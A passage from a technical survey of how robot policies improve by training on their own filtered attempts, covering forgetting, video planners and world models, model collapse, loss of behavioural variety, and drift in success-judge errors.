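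Zhou and colleagues also adjusted the robot's own attempts for speed. During practice, the arm tended to make smaller movements than in the original demonstrations, and imitating these would have slowed the policy down. To correct this, they added each action to the one after it. They also oversampled the practice data from a single scene tenfold, so that data equal in size to 3% of the original dataset made up about 30% of the training examples.

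### Forgetting, and how old data prevents it

Fine-tuning can improve a policy on one task while making it worse at others. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) show this on a two-armed robot in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*. The original policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, could interpret instructions but could not grasp with this robot's grippers. When told to pick up an unfamiliar object, it reached for the right one in 70% of trials but never lifted it. After training on 30 demonstrations of "pick up the green cube", it sometimes lifted objects, but reached for the right one in only 40% of trials.

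The probable reason is that every example had the same instruction. If the right action is always to reach for the green cube, a network can fit the data from the camera image alone, so training doesn't push it to use the instruction. Garg and colleagues then split the 30 demonstrations between a red and a green cube, with both cubes always on the table. The image alone no longer determined the action, and the policy reached for the right unfamiliar object in 50% of trials. This improvement is uncertain with only 20 trials per test, but on pick-and-place tasks the same change raised the figure from 45% to 75%. A robot that practises a single task in a fixed scene also produces a dataset with one instruction, so a team should vary the instruction within each scene.

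Varying the instruction did not preserve everything the original policy could do. When told to pick up an object and place it in a container, the original policy at least moved towards the container in 25% of trials, but after training on the two cube tasks, the policy never did.

To restore this behaviour, the team let the original policy attempt pick-and-place tasks on the same robot, and trained on those attempts together with the cube demonstrations. They discarded attempts in which the robot behaved unsafely or never approached the named object, but kept the other failures. In the 15 attempts they analysed, no grasp succeeded. Even so, the new policy completed 55% of pick-and-place trials, up from zero, and its success rate on the cubes rose from 65% to 90%. It could learn where to move and in what order from the failed attempts, and how to grasp from the demonstrations.

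This works because cloning a policy's unfiltered attempts pulls the new policy towards the old one. The same effect slows improvement when the unfiltered attempts are at the practice task itself. If half the training examples in the bottle problem were unfiltered lifts, one ideal round would raise success from 38% to 43.2% instead of 48.4%. The unfiltered attempts should therefore come mainly from skills the team wants to preserve.

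A larger simulated experiment compared several ways of preserving old skills. The policy first learned ten tasks, and the team then trained it on two new block-stacking tasks.

| Training data for the new tasks | Ten old tasks | Two new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on them | 90.8% | – |
| New demonstrations only | 16.6% | 93% |
| New demonstrations only, with an adapter | 28.0% | 87% |
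| Plus ten of the policy's own attempts per old task | 70.6% | 98% |
| Plus stored demonstrations of the old tasks | 85.6% | 97% |
| Plus stored demonstrations, with an adapter | 84.6% | 77% |

Stored demonstrations protected the old tasks best, so a team that has them should mix them in. The policy's own attempts are a good substitute when the original data is unavailable, as it often is for models from other companies. An adapter alone prevented little of the forgetting. However, mixing in the policy's own attempts lowered success at stacking unfamiliar objects from 57.0% to 44.5%. It also protected the old tasks less well when the researchers moved the main camera. Moving the camera reduced the policy's success on those tasks to 51.6%, and training on the new tasks then lowered it to 21.4%, or to 36.0% with the policy's own attempts mixed in.

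The right proportion of old data varies between projects. Garg and colleagues got their best results with equal shares of old and new data, which Kshitiz and colleagues also used for grocery packing. *CoachSI* used 80% demonstrations, and Zhou and colleagues used 80% original data for their policy covering all ten scenes. The variety of the old data also matters. In a validation test, halving the number of the robot's own attempts per old task lowered success on those tasks from 69.2% to 56.8%, even though these attempts still made up half of each training batch. On the real robot, training with too few of its own attempts made the gripper open and close repeatedly without lifting anything.

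Training a robot on its own attempts can also teach it bad habits. In one control experiment, Garg and colleagues filtered the attempts less carefully, and the resulting policy did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. None of the training recordings showed what to do after a successful placement, so the robot sometimes picked the object up again.

In all these experiments the new skill came from a person or a motion planner. A policy's own successes are closer to what it already does, so training on them may cause less forgetting. *Dream to Remember* (2026) summarises studies in which policies forgot little after reinforcement learning on their own fresh attempts through adapters, but much more when supervised training moved from task to task. Filtered behaviour cloning resembles both, since it is supervised training on the policy's own attempts. The paper's own method keeps only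 the opening observations of old tasks and regenerates the rest in a frozen world model, which saves storage and robot time.

### What a second round adds

A second round often improves success less than the first, but it can still make the robot faster. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* measured two rounds of folding T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts collected on four robots in each round. The first round raised success above 90%. The second mainly increased the number of items folded per hour, which ended up 50% higher than before practice. On a longer box-assembly task, success improved in both rounds, while the number of boxes per hour fell after the first and doubled by the end of the second. However, this task also used human corrections, with 600 unassisted and 360 corrected attempts per round. Training on both tasks also used failures, so these results only indicate what repeated filtering might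 achieve.

Fang and colleagues trained on successes alone and ran a second round on 30 of their 50 simulated tasks. They retrained from the base model each time, using all the data collected so far. Each row of the table shows results from 300 test episodes in randomly varied scenes.

| | Success | Calls to the language model | Cost per episode | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 97.3% | 20.7 | $1.32 | 3.13 min |
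| After one round | 98.7% | 11.0 | $0.68 | 1.57 min |
| After two rounds | 98.3% | 10.0 | $0.55 | 1.28 min |

The success rate was already close to its maximum, so the benefit was in cost and time. Before practice, the agent called the policy only when the robot was about to touch an object. Afterwards, the agent could hand over the whole task at the start and step in only if the policy got stuck. The second round lowered cost by 19% and time by 18%, and by 27% and 24% in scenes with unfamiliar textures, objects and lighting.

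The new weights were only one cause of these savings. In each round the agent also explored the tasks again and updated its notes, and after the first retraining the team changed the agent's instructions to allow earlier handovers. The high success rate also depends on the agent. Without it, a policy trained on the cleaned recordings from both rounds succeeded 69.7% of the time on the same 30 tasks. Collecting the data for both rounds cost about $1,013 in language-model fees. Saving $0.77 per episode would cover that after about 1,300 episodes, not counting the cost of training and exploration.

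## When the model being trained generates video

A video model can serve as a planner, generating clips that a separate component turns into actions, or as a world model, predicting the results of actions so that a policy can make attempts without moving the robot. When a planner generates a physically impossible clip, the robot will usually fail to follow it, and the filter will discard the attempt. But if a world model wrongly shows a grasp succeeding, the error can go straight into the training data, because no real attempt contradicts it.

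### How VideoAgent turns a clip into practice

VideoAgent, the planner that Soni and colleagues built in 2024, goes through six steps.

1. A video diffusion model takes the current camera image and the instruction, and generates a short clip in which the robot completes the task.
2. The model refines the clip. It has learned to turn its own low-quality samples into better ones, so a further pass can clean up a flawed clip.
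3. A vision-language model accepts or rejects the result.
4. Optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, shows how the object moves in the clip. From this the system computes how the gripper has to move.
5. The robot carries out the motion, and a success judge labels the outcome.
6. Successful trajectories join the data for fine-tuning the video model.

Soni and colleagues tested VideoAgent on Meta-World, a suite of simulated tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. The original planner succeeded 19.6% of the time, and refinement raised this to 22.3%. Replanning, in which the model generates a new clip partway through an attempt, helped much more, raising the original planner's success rate to 43.1% with no change to its weights. VideoAgent with replanning and online data reached 53.7%. This gain of 10.6 points includes the effect of refinement, so the online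 data accounts for only part of it.

Splitting the work between a planner and an action component makes failures harder to use. If the clip is good but the optical flow is wrong, the attempt fails and the filter discards the good clip with it. Optical flow also captures only visible motion, so it can't determine how hard the robot should grip.

### Training on the recording instead of the plan

After a successful attempt, the model could be trained on either the clip it generated beforehand or the camera recording of what happened. VideoAgent's online stage uses recordings, since it collects its trajectories from the environment. The choice matters because a success label applies to the outcome, not the plan. A robot can open a drawer even though the generated clip showed its fingers passing through the handle. Training on that clip would reinforce the error, while the recording shows only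 physically possible motion.

Training on recordings also changes what a round can achieve. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the planner generates clip $x$, and let $K(y\mid x)$ be the probability that following $x$ produces recording $y$. With unlimited data, fine-tuning on the recorded successes moves the planner towards

$$p_+(y)=\frac{S(y)\,\sum_x p_0(x)\,K(y\mid x)}{\rho},$$

where $S(y)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\rho$ is the overall success rate. Unlike a policy that trains on its own successes, a planner can therefore learn motions that it never generated, because the robot sometimes departs from the plan and succeeds anyway.

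However, the guarantee that an ideal round never lowers the success rate no longer holds, because a robot that follows clip $y$ may not reproduce $y$. Suppose a drawer opens only if the hand reaches forward by 8 to 10 cm, and the action component always stops 1 cm short. When the planner generates a clip of a 10 cm reach, the arm moves 9 cm and opens the drawer. A planner trained on that recording generates a 9 cm reach, and the arm moves 8 cm. After another round, the arm moves 7 cm and fails. Training the action component on the same recordings would correct this, because they contain the commands that produced each movement.

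Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning*, update both components in this way in simulation. Their system, SILVR, replaces optical flow with an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts the action leading from one frame to the next. Updating this component is optional, and CoachSI trains only the video part of its policy. The team trained SILVR on demonstrations of eight Meta-World tasks and then had it practise twelve others, with 30 attempts per task in each round. For comparison, they ran filtered behaviour cloning on an ordinary policy with the same demonstrations and number of attempts. The table shows average success rates on the twelve new tasks.

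| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVR, simulator rule as judge | 14.7% | 27.7% | 33.5% | 43.5% | 44.2% |
| SILVR, vision-language model as judge | 17.0% | 24.4% | 28.7% | 34.4% | 38.4% |
| Ordinary policy, simulator rule as judge | 5.6% | 12.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 23.2% |

The planner's higher starting rate probably explains part of its lead. On average, it began with four or five successes per task to learn from, while the policy had fewer than two. With a vision-language model as the judge, SILVR gained 21 points instead of 29 in four rounds. In a ten-round run, improvement nearly stopped after the fifth round. Luo and colleagues suspect this happened because the planner kept collecting similar attempts.

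On a real arm, the team tested cups and drawers in colours that the demonstrations had not included. Here they combined the small planner with a large video model trained on internet video. Both models look at the same noisy clip $x_t$, and each predicts the noise to remove. The system uses the combination

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{g}}(x_t)+\alpha\big[\epsilon_{\text{g}}(x_t\mid l)-\epsilon_{\text{g}}(x_t)+\gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid l)\big].$$

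Here $\epsilon_{\text{g}}$ is the large model, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the small one, and $l$ is the instruction. The difference between the two $\epsilon_{\text{g}}$ terms in the bracket pushes the clip towards what the instruction describes, and the last term pulls it towards the look and movement of this robot. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of these effects. Fine-tuning changes only the small model.

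With the large model, success on both tasks rose over the rounds. Without it, practice helped little or made the planner worse. The combined system also kept improving when the team trained it on every attempt, unfiltered, whereas unfiltered training in Meta-World without the large model gave only marginal gains. Luo and colleagues explain that the small model can learn from even a failed recording what the scene looks like and how things in it move, while the large model provides information about what the instruction means. Filtering may therefore matter less for this kind of planner than for a policy, though each round had only 30 to 36 attempts.

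Generating video during a task is slow, so the team trained a small policy to imitate the planner after its fourth round of practice. The policy succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the planner, so a robot can practise with a planner and then work without one.

### Imagined attempts in VLAW

To make an attempt inside a world model, the policy receives a real starting image and chooses an action. The world model generates the images that would follow, the policy chooses its next action based on those, and so on. These attempts need no resets and cause no wear on the robot, and a computer can run many at once.

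*VLAW* shows why an off-the-shelf world model is not good enough for this. Most robot recordings are demonstrations, in which nearly every grasp works, so a model trained on them tends to predict success. The team replayed recorded actions in their world model and checked 50 clips in which the robot touched or moved something. A model fine-tuned only on expert recordings showed 11 of the 20 real failures as successes. After further training on the policy's own attempts, including failures, it showed one of the 20 as a success. It showed 26 of the 30 real successes correctly, down from 28.

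This kind of error contaminates the data even if the success judge reads every video correctly. The earlier formula for the share of failures in the kept data also applies here, with $f$ as the share of real failures that the world model turns into successes and $a$ as the share of real successes that it preserves. The policy initially succeeded in 46% of attempts. If the rates for single interactions held for whole attempts, 41% of the imagined successes would be false with the model trained on expert recordings, and 6% with the other model. The 6% figure is uncertain, because one error in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 25%, which would make a quarter of the imagined successes false. The model can also make more errors in attempts with several interactions.

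The full loop alternates between improving the world model and improving the policy. In each round, a real arm makes 50 attempts at each of five kinds of task. The team fine-tunes the world model on all these attempts, mixed with the model's original training data, and then uses it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. The policy trains on the real and imagined successes by ordinary behaviour cloning. The comparison policy trains only on real successes, from the same number of real attempts.

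| Task | Before | Real only, round 1 | Real only, round 2 | With imagined, round 1 | With imagined, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 62% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 92% |
| Erasing a whiteboard | 46% | 62% | 76% | 72% | 86% |
| Opening a book | 56% | 72% | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| Scooping snacks | 44% | 64% | 74% | 72% | 92% |
| Drawing a circle | 22% | 46% | 56% | 68% | 78% |
| Average | 46.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 86.8% |

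One round with imagined attempts worked about as well as two rounds without them, with 250 fewer real attempts. The final advantage was 11.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 18 if the 250 test trials per policy were independent. The advantage was largest for scooping and drawing, where the policy started out worst and so had the fewest real successes to learn from.

Imagined practice can also produce successes from difficult starting states. When the real robot failed to pick up a scoop, for example, the team generated many alternative attempts from the first image of the failed one, and some succeeded. On the drawing task, performance dropped when the team left out the real successes, so the imagined data did not make them redundant. Performance also dropped when the team halved the number of imagined attempts.

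The success judge was a small vision-language model fine-tuned on labels from the first round's real attempts. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, its yes-or-no answers accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. The team instead used the model's probability of answering "yes" and accepted only attempts for which this exceeded 0.8, which greatly reduced false acceptances. A strict threshold is much less wasteful here than on a real robot because replacing a rejected attempt takes only computation.

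### Whether the imagined result follows from the actions

A threshold on the judge's confidence cannot filter out a convincing video of an outcome the actions would not have caused. Suppose the policy reaches 3 cm to the left of a cup, but the world model shows the hand closing round it. The judge correctly reports that the video shows a grasp, and behaviour cloning then teaches the policy to reach to the left of cups.

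In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this by running the same actions from the same starting state in a world model and in a conventional simulator. Their 1,750 test cases included expert demonstrations, expert actions replayed from a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions chosen by a learned policy, and actions sampled from everything the arm could feasibly do. A separate network estimated each gripper's position and rotation from the generated video, so the team could compare the gripper's path with the true one. They gave a fixed penalty to clips in which the arm blurred or vanished.

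All six world models trained on expert demonstrations did worse on the other kinds of action. Their path error, which Chen and colleagues express in metres although it also counts rotation, grew by the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.5 cm, and the share of visually broken clips rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. An error of a few centimetres can make a robot miss its grasp, and a policy in training is likely to produce actions that no expert would. Training on a broader range of actions reduced the errors of all six models.

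The team also reproduced VLAW's loop in simulation, with a different policy and a task that involved rotating a QR code. The success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and 14% after two. They trace the decline to two faults in the imagined attempts. Some attempts made no real progress, or seemed to make progress only because of visual glitches, such as a disappearing gripper. In others, the motion looked plausible but did not match the actions. In an example from another task, the world model showed the robot lifting and emptying a cup, but the same actions in the simulator left the cup where it was. The different policy and task may also help explain why this result differs from VLAW's.

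They then added a second filter. An imagined attempt must first score above 0.8 for progress on the task. The team then adds up the commanded movements to find the path that the gripper should have taken, and compares its rotation with the rotation visible in the video. They keep attempt $z$ if

$$\frac{r(z)-\mu_r}{s_r}-\lambda\,\frac{d(z)-\mu_d}{s_d}\;\le\;\eta .$$

Here $r(z)$ is the rotation mismatch, divided by the median mismatch of all attempts that passed the progress test in that round. $d(z)$ is the distance between where the gripper would close if it followed the commands and where an expert's gripper closed. The values $\mu$ and $s$ put the two measures on a common scale, $\lambda$ sets the weight of $d(z)$, and $\eta$ is the cutoff.

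This filter removed between half and two thirds of the attempts that had passed the progress test, but it has weaknesses. Because of the minus sign, the filter is more likely to keep an attempt when the gripper closes further from the expert's position, which can offset a larger rotation mismatch. The mismatch is also relative to the round's median, so if the world model became twice as inaccurate on every attempt, $r(z)$ would not change and the filter would keep the same attempts. The filter also compares only rotation between the commands and the video, so the video in the cup example could pass if the hand turned correctly but moved to the wrong place.

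Chen and colleagues also built a world model, WorldSync, that they trained on expert and non-expert actions. Part of its training uses pairs of recordings, A and B, with the same start but different actions. The model learns to predict $v=\epsilon-x$, the difference between random noise $\epsilon$ and the true video $x$. If both predictions use the same noise, subtracting them cancels it, and the extra loss is

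$$\mathcal L=\big\|(v^A-v^B)-(x^B-x^A)\big\|^2 .$$

A model that ignores the actions predicts the same video for both, so the first bracket is zero and the loss stays high. In a test on ten tasks, broader training data reduced the overall error score from 0.035 to 0.026. This loss, together with another that makes the model's internal features predict the arm's motion, reduced it to 0.019.

The team then ran two versions of the improvement loop, one with WorldSync and one with Ctrl-World, the model used in *VLAW*, here trained on expert demonstrations. Both versions included the new filter. On a simulated bin-emptying task, two rounds raised success from 52% to 65% with WorldSync and to 57% with Ctrl-World. With 100 test episodes, chance could explain the difference between the two. The difference was clearer on real robots, which were tested on four tasks with 25 trials each. The starting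 policies succeeded in 59 of the 100 trials. Practice with WorldSync raised that to 78, and practice with Ctrl-World raised it to 61. On the task of putting pens in a holder, practice with Ctrl-World lowered the success rate from 72% to 64%.

The experiment supports using a world model that follows actions more closely, but WorldSync was also trained on a wider range of actions, so the results don't isolate the effect of its design. They don't show how much the new filter contributed either, because both versions used it. Each policy also trained on real successes and expert demonstrations, and the experiment didn't compare them with a policy trained only on those.

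### When an imagined success can replace a real one

Imagined successes are most trustworthy when the world model has recently trained on the same policy's attempts at the same task, including the failures. VLAW's gains came under these conditions, but the conditions are not enough, since the failed reproduction also updated its world model every round. The world model's most dangerous errors, like a judge's, are those that consistently favour one bad method, and more imagined attempts would only strengthen the mistake.

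Before training on each new batch of real attempts, a team can use it to test the world model. They replay the recorded actions in the model from the recorded starting images and count how many real failures it shows as successes. A policy that succeeds 74% of the time would produce about 65 failures in 250 attempts. If the world model showed three of those failures as successes, the 95% interval for its error rate would run from about 1% to 13%. The test needs no extra robot time, but it applies only to actions similar to those the current policy takes, so the team has to repeat it after each update.

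Real attempts are also needed to check anything the cameras do not show, such as whether a grip is firm enough or a plug is fully in. Only real trials can establish whether the updated policy is better, because a world model that wrongly shows the policy's actions working would also overstate the policy's success rate.

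## Loss of variety over repeated rounds

A policy can lose ways of doing a task even when the success judge makes no mistakes. Ordinary tests may not reveal this, because a policy that always grips a bottle from the left can succeed as often as one that uses both sides, as long as nothing blocks the left side.

### Why equally good actions do not stay equal

An ideal round of training multiplies each action's probability by $Q/V$, the action's chance of success divided by the policy's average chance of success. Two actions with the same chance of success therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities over any number of rounds. If a policy narrows, either the actions had unequal success rates, there were too few successes to reflect the true ratio, or training did not reach the ideal update.

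Narrowing due to unequal success rates is the method's main purpose. In the bottle example, it raised the wrap grip from 10% to 96.5% of attempts. It does harm only if conditions later change to favour a grip that the policy has dropped.

Stopping training early can widen the gap in probability between two equally good actions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses this for language models trained by reinforcement learning, and the same arithmetic applies to cloning. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score per grip. It uses a left grip in 40% of attempts and a right grip in 20%. Both always work, and the remaining 40% of attempts fail. The successes contain two left grips for every right one, and training to completion reproduces that ratio. But one gradient step raises each grip's score in proportion to the difference between its share of the successes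 and its current probability, which is 0.27 for the left grip and 0.13 for the right. With a step size of 1, the ratio rises from 2 to about 2.3. Further steps on the same successes would bring it back to 2, but a team that stops early and collects new attempts starts the next round from the higher ratio.

### Twenty successes per round

The effect of small samples is easiest to see with two grips that work equally well. Suppose the policy uses each half the time, and the team refits it every round on 20 fresh successes and nothing else. If one grip has share $x$, the number of times it appears among the next $n$ successes is binomial, so its new share $x'$ has mean $x$ and variance $x(1-x)/n$. It follows that

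$$\mathbb E[x'(1-x')]=x(1-x)\Big(1-\frac1n\Big).$$

If a robot uses one of two grips in a share $x$ of its attempts, the chance that two attempts use different grips is $2x(1-x)$. When each round trains on 20 successes, the expected value of this chance shrinks by a twentieth per round. After ten rounds it has fallen from 50% to about 30%, and there is about an 18% chance that one grip has disappeared.

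Neither grip has an advantage, and averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, each keeps a share of one half. In any single run, though, a grip's share drifts until it reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that one behaviour is certain to take over eventually, and that each behaviour's chance of doing so equals its starting share. The paper also shows that this can take a long time. A behaviour that appeared $\lambda$ times in the original data survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$, so one that appeared 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds. Rare behaviours can disappear much sooner. A grip with a 5% share has a 36% chance of not appearing among the next 20 successes.

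Most robot projects run only a few rounds. Three rounds of 20 successes would remove 14% of the variety by this measure, and three rounds of 250 would remove about 1%. However, 250 successes spread over many objects and positions may include only a handful for any one situation, so the 1% figure is optimistic. Chance can also have a larger effect than real differences between options. In Russo's near-tied two-armed bandit, an ideal round moves the better option's share by half a percentage point, while sampling 20 successes moves it by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

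Keeping all past successes changes the outcome. Each new batch of 20 then makes up a smaller part of the pool, so its random excess of one grip matters less and less. The expected value of $x(1-x)$ falls by a factor of $1-\frac{1}{nk^2}$ in round $k$, and the product of all these factors is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\Big)=\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n},$$

which is 0.92 for $n=20$. The loss is under 8% after ten rounds and never much exceeds 8%. The share settles at a random value, typically about 14 points from one half, and a grip that appears in the pool never drops to zero.

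### The model-collapse debate

The same mathematics underlies a dispute about generative models trained on their own output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this process model collapse: a model first loses rare events and later converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original. They showed that sampling alone is enough to cause it when each generation trains only on the previous one's output. In a test with a small language model, performance fell over the generations, but only slightly when a random 10% of the original data stayed in each training set.

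One reply, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), was that keeping the real data and adding each round's generated data to it avoids collapse. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) compared this with replacing the data each round, using a Gaussian model. The variance goes to zero with replacement, but with accumulation its expected value settles at 0.92 of its original value for 20 samples a round, the same fraction as for the grips.

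Accumulation limits the error without removing it, but fresh real data can remove it. In November 2026, Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved this for a Gaussian model that keeps everything and cannot tell real samples from generated ones. If $1-\alpha_t$ is the expected fraction of real samples in batch $t$, $n_b(t)$ is the size of that batch and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the pool after adding it, the model converges to the truth exactly when

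$$\sum_t (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_b(t)}{N_{t+1}}=\infty .$$

Any fixed fraction of real data satisfies this condition. If all batches are the same size, a fraction that shrinks like $1/\log t$ also satisfies it, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ does not. However, convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated, so a tiny fraction of real data gives little protection over a realistic number of rounds.

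Another reply was that people usually check generated data before training on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued that selection can prevent collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became clearer when a verifier removed poor samples, but degraded badly without one. Their theory, based on linear regression, predicts that the model will converge to the verifier's estimate of the truth, so the early gains can reverse if the verifier is biased. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) also concludes that verification shifts the risk from the model imitating itself to the model imitating the verifier's errors.

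Verification alone does not preserve variety. Qiao and colleagues prove that if selection keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, the variance goes to zero even when the model keeps all past data.

### What carries over to a robot

The theorems about collapse measure distance from the original data. A robot does not have to reproduce its demonstrations, so departing from them is harmless if it still completes the task in all the conditions that matter.

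A recorded attempt on a real robot is also only partly the model's own output, since the physical world determines what follows each action. But the physical world doesn't correct the mix of actions. If a robot happens to use the left grip in 14 of its 20 successes, the fact that all 20 worked does nothing to restore the original balance between grips. Under Turgeman and Tirer's theorem, the robot's own successes therefore count as generated data about which grip to use. Only new demonstrations, or another source with the original mix, would count as real data.

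The success filter is less severe than the selection Qiao and colleagues study, because it accepts every successful way of doing the task. A team that keeps only the fastest or smoothest successes loses this advantage.

### Correct answers that crowd out other correct answers

Controlled studies of language models show that outputs lose variety even when the labels are perfect. Lochab and colleagues used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, to train a small policy with three correct outputs. Even when the outputs started out equally likely, an arbitrary one came to dominate. The objective rewards every correct answer equally, so nothing in it restores an answer that has become rarer by chance.

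*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares GRPO with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees one correct answer and guides the training of the original. The models had to find a path through a graph whose branches each had a theme, such as birds or fruits, and the researchers counted the themes in 64 answers to measure how many routes a model used. The self-distilled models did well on the first try, but further tries rarely solved additional problems, and they used the fewest themes. When the researchers removed an edge from the branches leading to one of the two targets, the self-distilled models failed completely.

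Their theory explains part of the difference. The ideal solution under reinforcement learning preserves the relative probabilities of equally correct answers, whereas self-distillation favours answers similar to the sampled one, which is usually common. Filtered behaviour cloning is not guided by a sampled answer in this way and is closer to the reinforcement learning case. The experiment therefore shows the harm that losing variety can do, but not how fast a robot would lose it.

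Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, varied how far an update could move a policy. In a toy navigation task with four equally good goals, the original policy reached all four. They left its weights unchanged and used reinforcement learning to shift the random noise from which it generates actions, limiting the average squared size of the shift. With a limit of 0.01 or 0.05, the policy still reached several goals, but with 0.1 it went to only one. The smallest limit also gave the least precise paths. In a longer task with several routes around obstacles, the policy still took more than one route with limits of 0.01 and 0.05, but with 0.3 its attempts concentrated around one. These limits apply to the noise, so the same values can't be carried over to fine-tuning weights by cloning.

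### A growing region of solved starts

Repeated filtering does not necessarily narrow the range of situations a robot can handle. Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, tested this with ORCHID, a simulated system in which a planner generates eight images of intermediate goals and a controller moves the arm from one to the next. Both train on the successful attempts. In the main test, the robot attempts up to five tasks in a row, and the table shows the average number completed.

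| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 2.69 | 3.64 | 4.05 | 4.28 |
| Latest successes only | 2.69 | 3.52 | 3.76 | 3.80 |
| Latest successes, standard starts only | 2.69 | 2.50 | – | – |

The last row shows narrowing most clearly. In the other two rows, most practice attempts began where an earlier attempt had ended, with drawers open and blocks moved. When the team used only the standard starting positions, one round raised success on the first task from 83.9% to 88.5% but cut the rate of completing all five from 29.2% to 15.1%. Every success in the data was real, but the data contained too few of the situations that arise later in a sequence.

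Keeping all the data worked better than using only the latest successes, which is consistent with the sampling argument. But the latest-only version also had far fewer training updates, and Grislain and colleagues think this may explain why it levelled off.

The region of starting states from which the training data contained a success grew in area from 79.7 to 85.6, 90.7 and 94.5 over three rounds. This growth shows that practice added successes from new starting states, but not whether the policy stopped succeeding from earlier ones, because a region drawn around an accumulating dataset cannot shrink. The area also doesn't measure how many ways the robot could do a task from each start.

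### What to monitor and what to change

A better test of coverage is to run the current policy from the same set of starting states after every round and record which ones it still succeeds from. The set should include awkward states, such as those left by earlier tasks.

Tracking strategies requires defining them, for example by which side the gripper approaches from, and counting them among the successes from each start. If the strategies have shares $x_i$, the effective number is $1/\sum_i x_i^2$. Two grips used equally give 2, and a 90/10 split gives 1.2. Measuring the randomness of individual actions is easier but less reliable. As Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, different joint movements can produce nearly the same hand motion. They instead give the policy a hidden code for each attempt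 and train a classifier to recover the code from the states the robot visits. If the classifier succeeds, the codes correspond to visibly different behaviours. They then reward the policy for keeping these behaviours distinguishable while it learns the task.

Some loss of variety is unavoidable as a policy stops making mistakes. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a study of language models playing games, separates this loss from unnecessary loss by computing the highest entropy (a measure of spread) possible at a given accuracy. Suppose two of four grips always work and two always fail. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time can have up to 1.47 bits of entropy. If it uses one good grip 88% of the time, the other 2%, and each bad grip 5%, its entropy is only 0.71 bits. In the game study, variety fell much faster than accuracy rose, mostly in the first few passes through the training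 data, so a team should measure variety early.

Tests with a deliberate disturbance show whether the lost variety matters. If an obstacle blocks the left grip, a policy that uses both sides equally has a 97% chance of trying the right grip at least once in five attempts, compared with 23% for a policy that uses the right grip 5% of the time.

The most direct remedy for sampling error is to keep old successes, though this can slow improvement. Keeping a fixed fraction of demonstrations in the training data also helps, and it guards against forgetting. If half of the training data in the two-grip example always came from demonstrations split evenly between the grips, each grip's share would stay within about 6 percentage points of 50% in a typical round, instead of drifting to 0 or 100%.

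Teams can also correct the balance when they select data. ORCHID makes up to five attempts from each start, keeps only the first success and collects the same number of successes for every task. A start from which the robot succeeds 30% of the time then yields a success 83% of the time, so it counts almost as much as an easy one. The same idea works for strategies if each gets equal total weight in training. Lochab and colleagues similarly penalize uneven use of correct answers. On one set of competition problems, the penalty raised the chance of solving a problem within 64 tries by up to 10 percentage points, with little change in first-try accuracy. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) show in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that selecting by several criteria can preserve variety where a single fixed one would not. A robot team that wants to rank successes by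 quality might therefore keep some for speed and others for gentle handling.

None of these remedies can recover a strategy that has disappeared from both the policy and the stored data. Earlier policies may still produce it, so they are worth saving.

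## Errors of the success judge as the policy changes

A success judge can become less reliable from one round to the next even if nobody changes it. Filtering keeps the failures the judge misses, and the robot then trains on them, so they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Training also changes how the robot behaves, and the remaining failures may be harder to recognise than the original ones. A team that measures the judge's accuracy only before training will miss both effects.

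### A policy with three outcomes

Suppose a policy chooses directly among three outcomes. It succeeds in 30% of attempts, fails obviously in 50%, and performs the right action on the wrong object in 20%. The judge accepts 90% of the successes, 5% of the obvious failures and 60% of the wrong-object failures. An ideal round of training multiplies each outcome's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

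| Rounds completed | Success | Obvious failure | Wrong-object failure | Share of all failures that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| 1 | 65% | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| 2 | 77% | 0.4% | 23% | 59% |
| 3 | 83% | under 0.1% | 16% | 60% |

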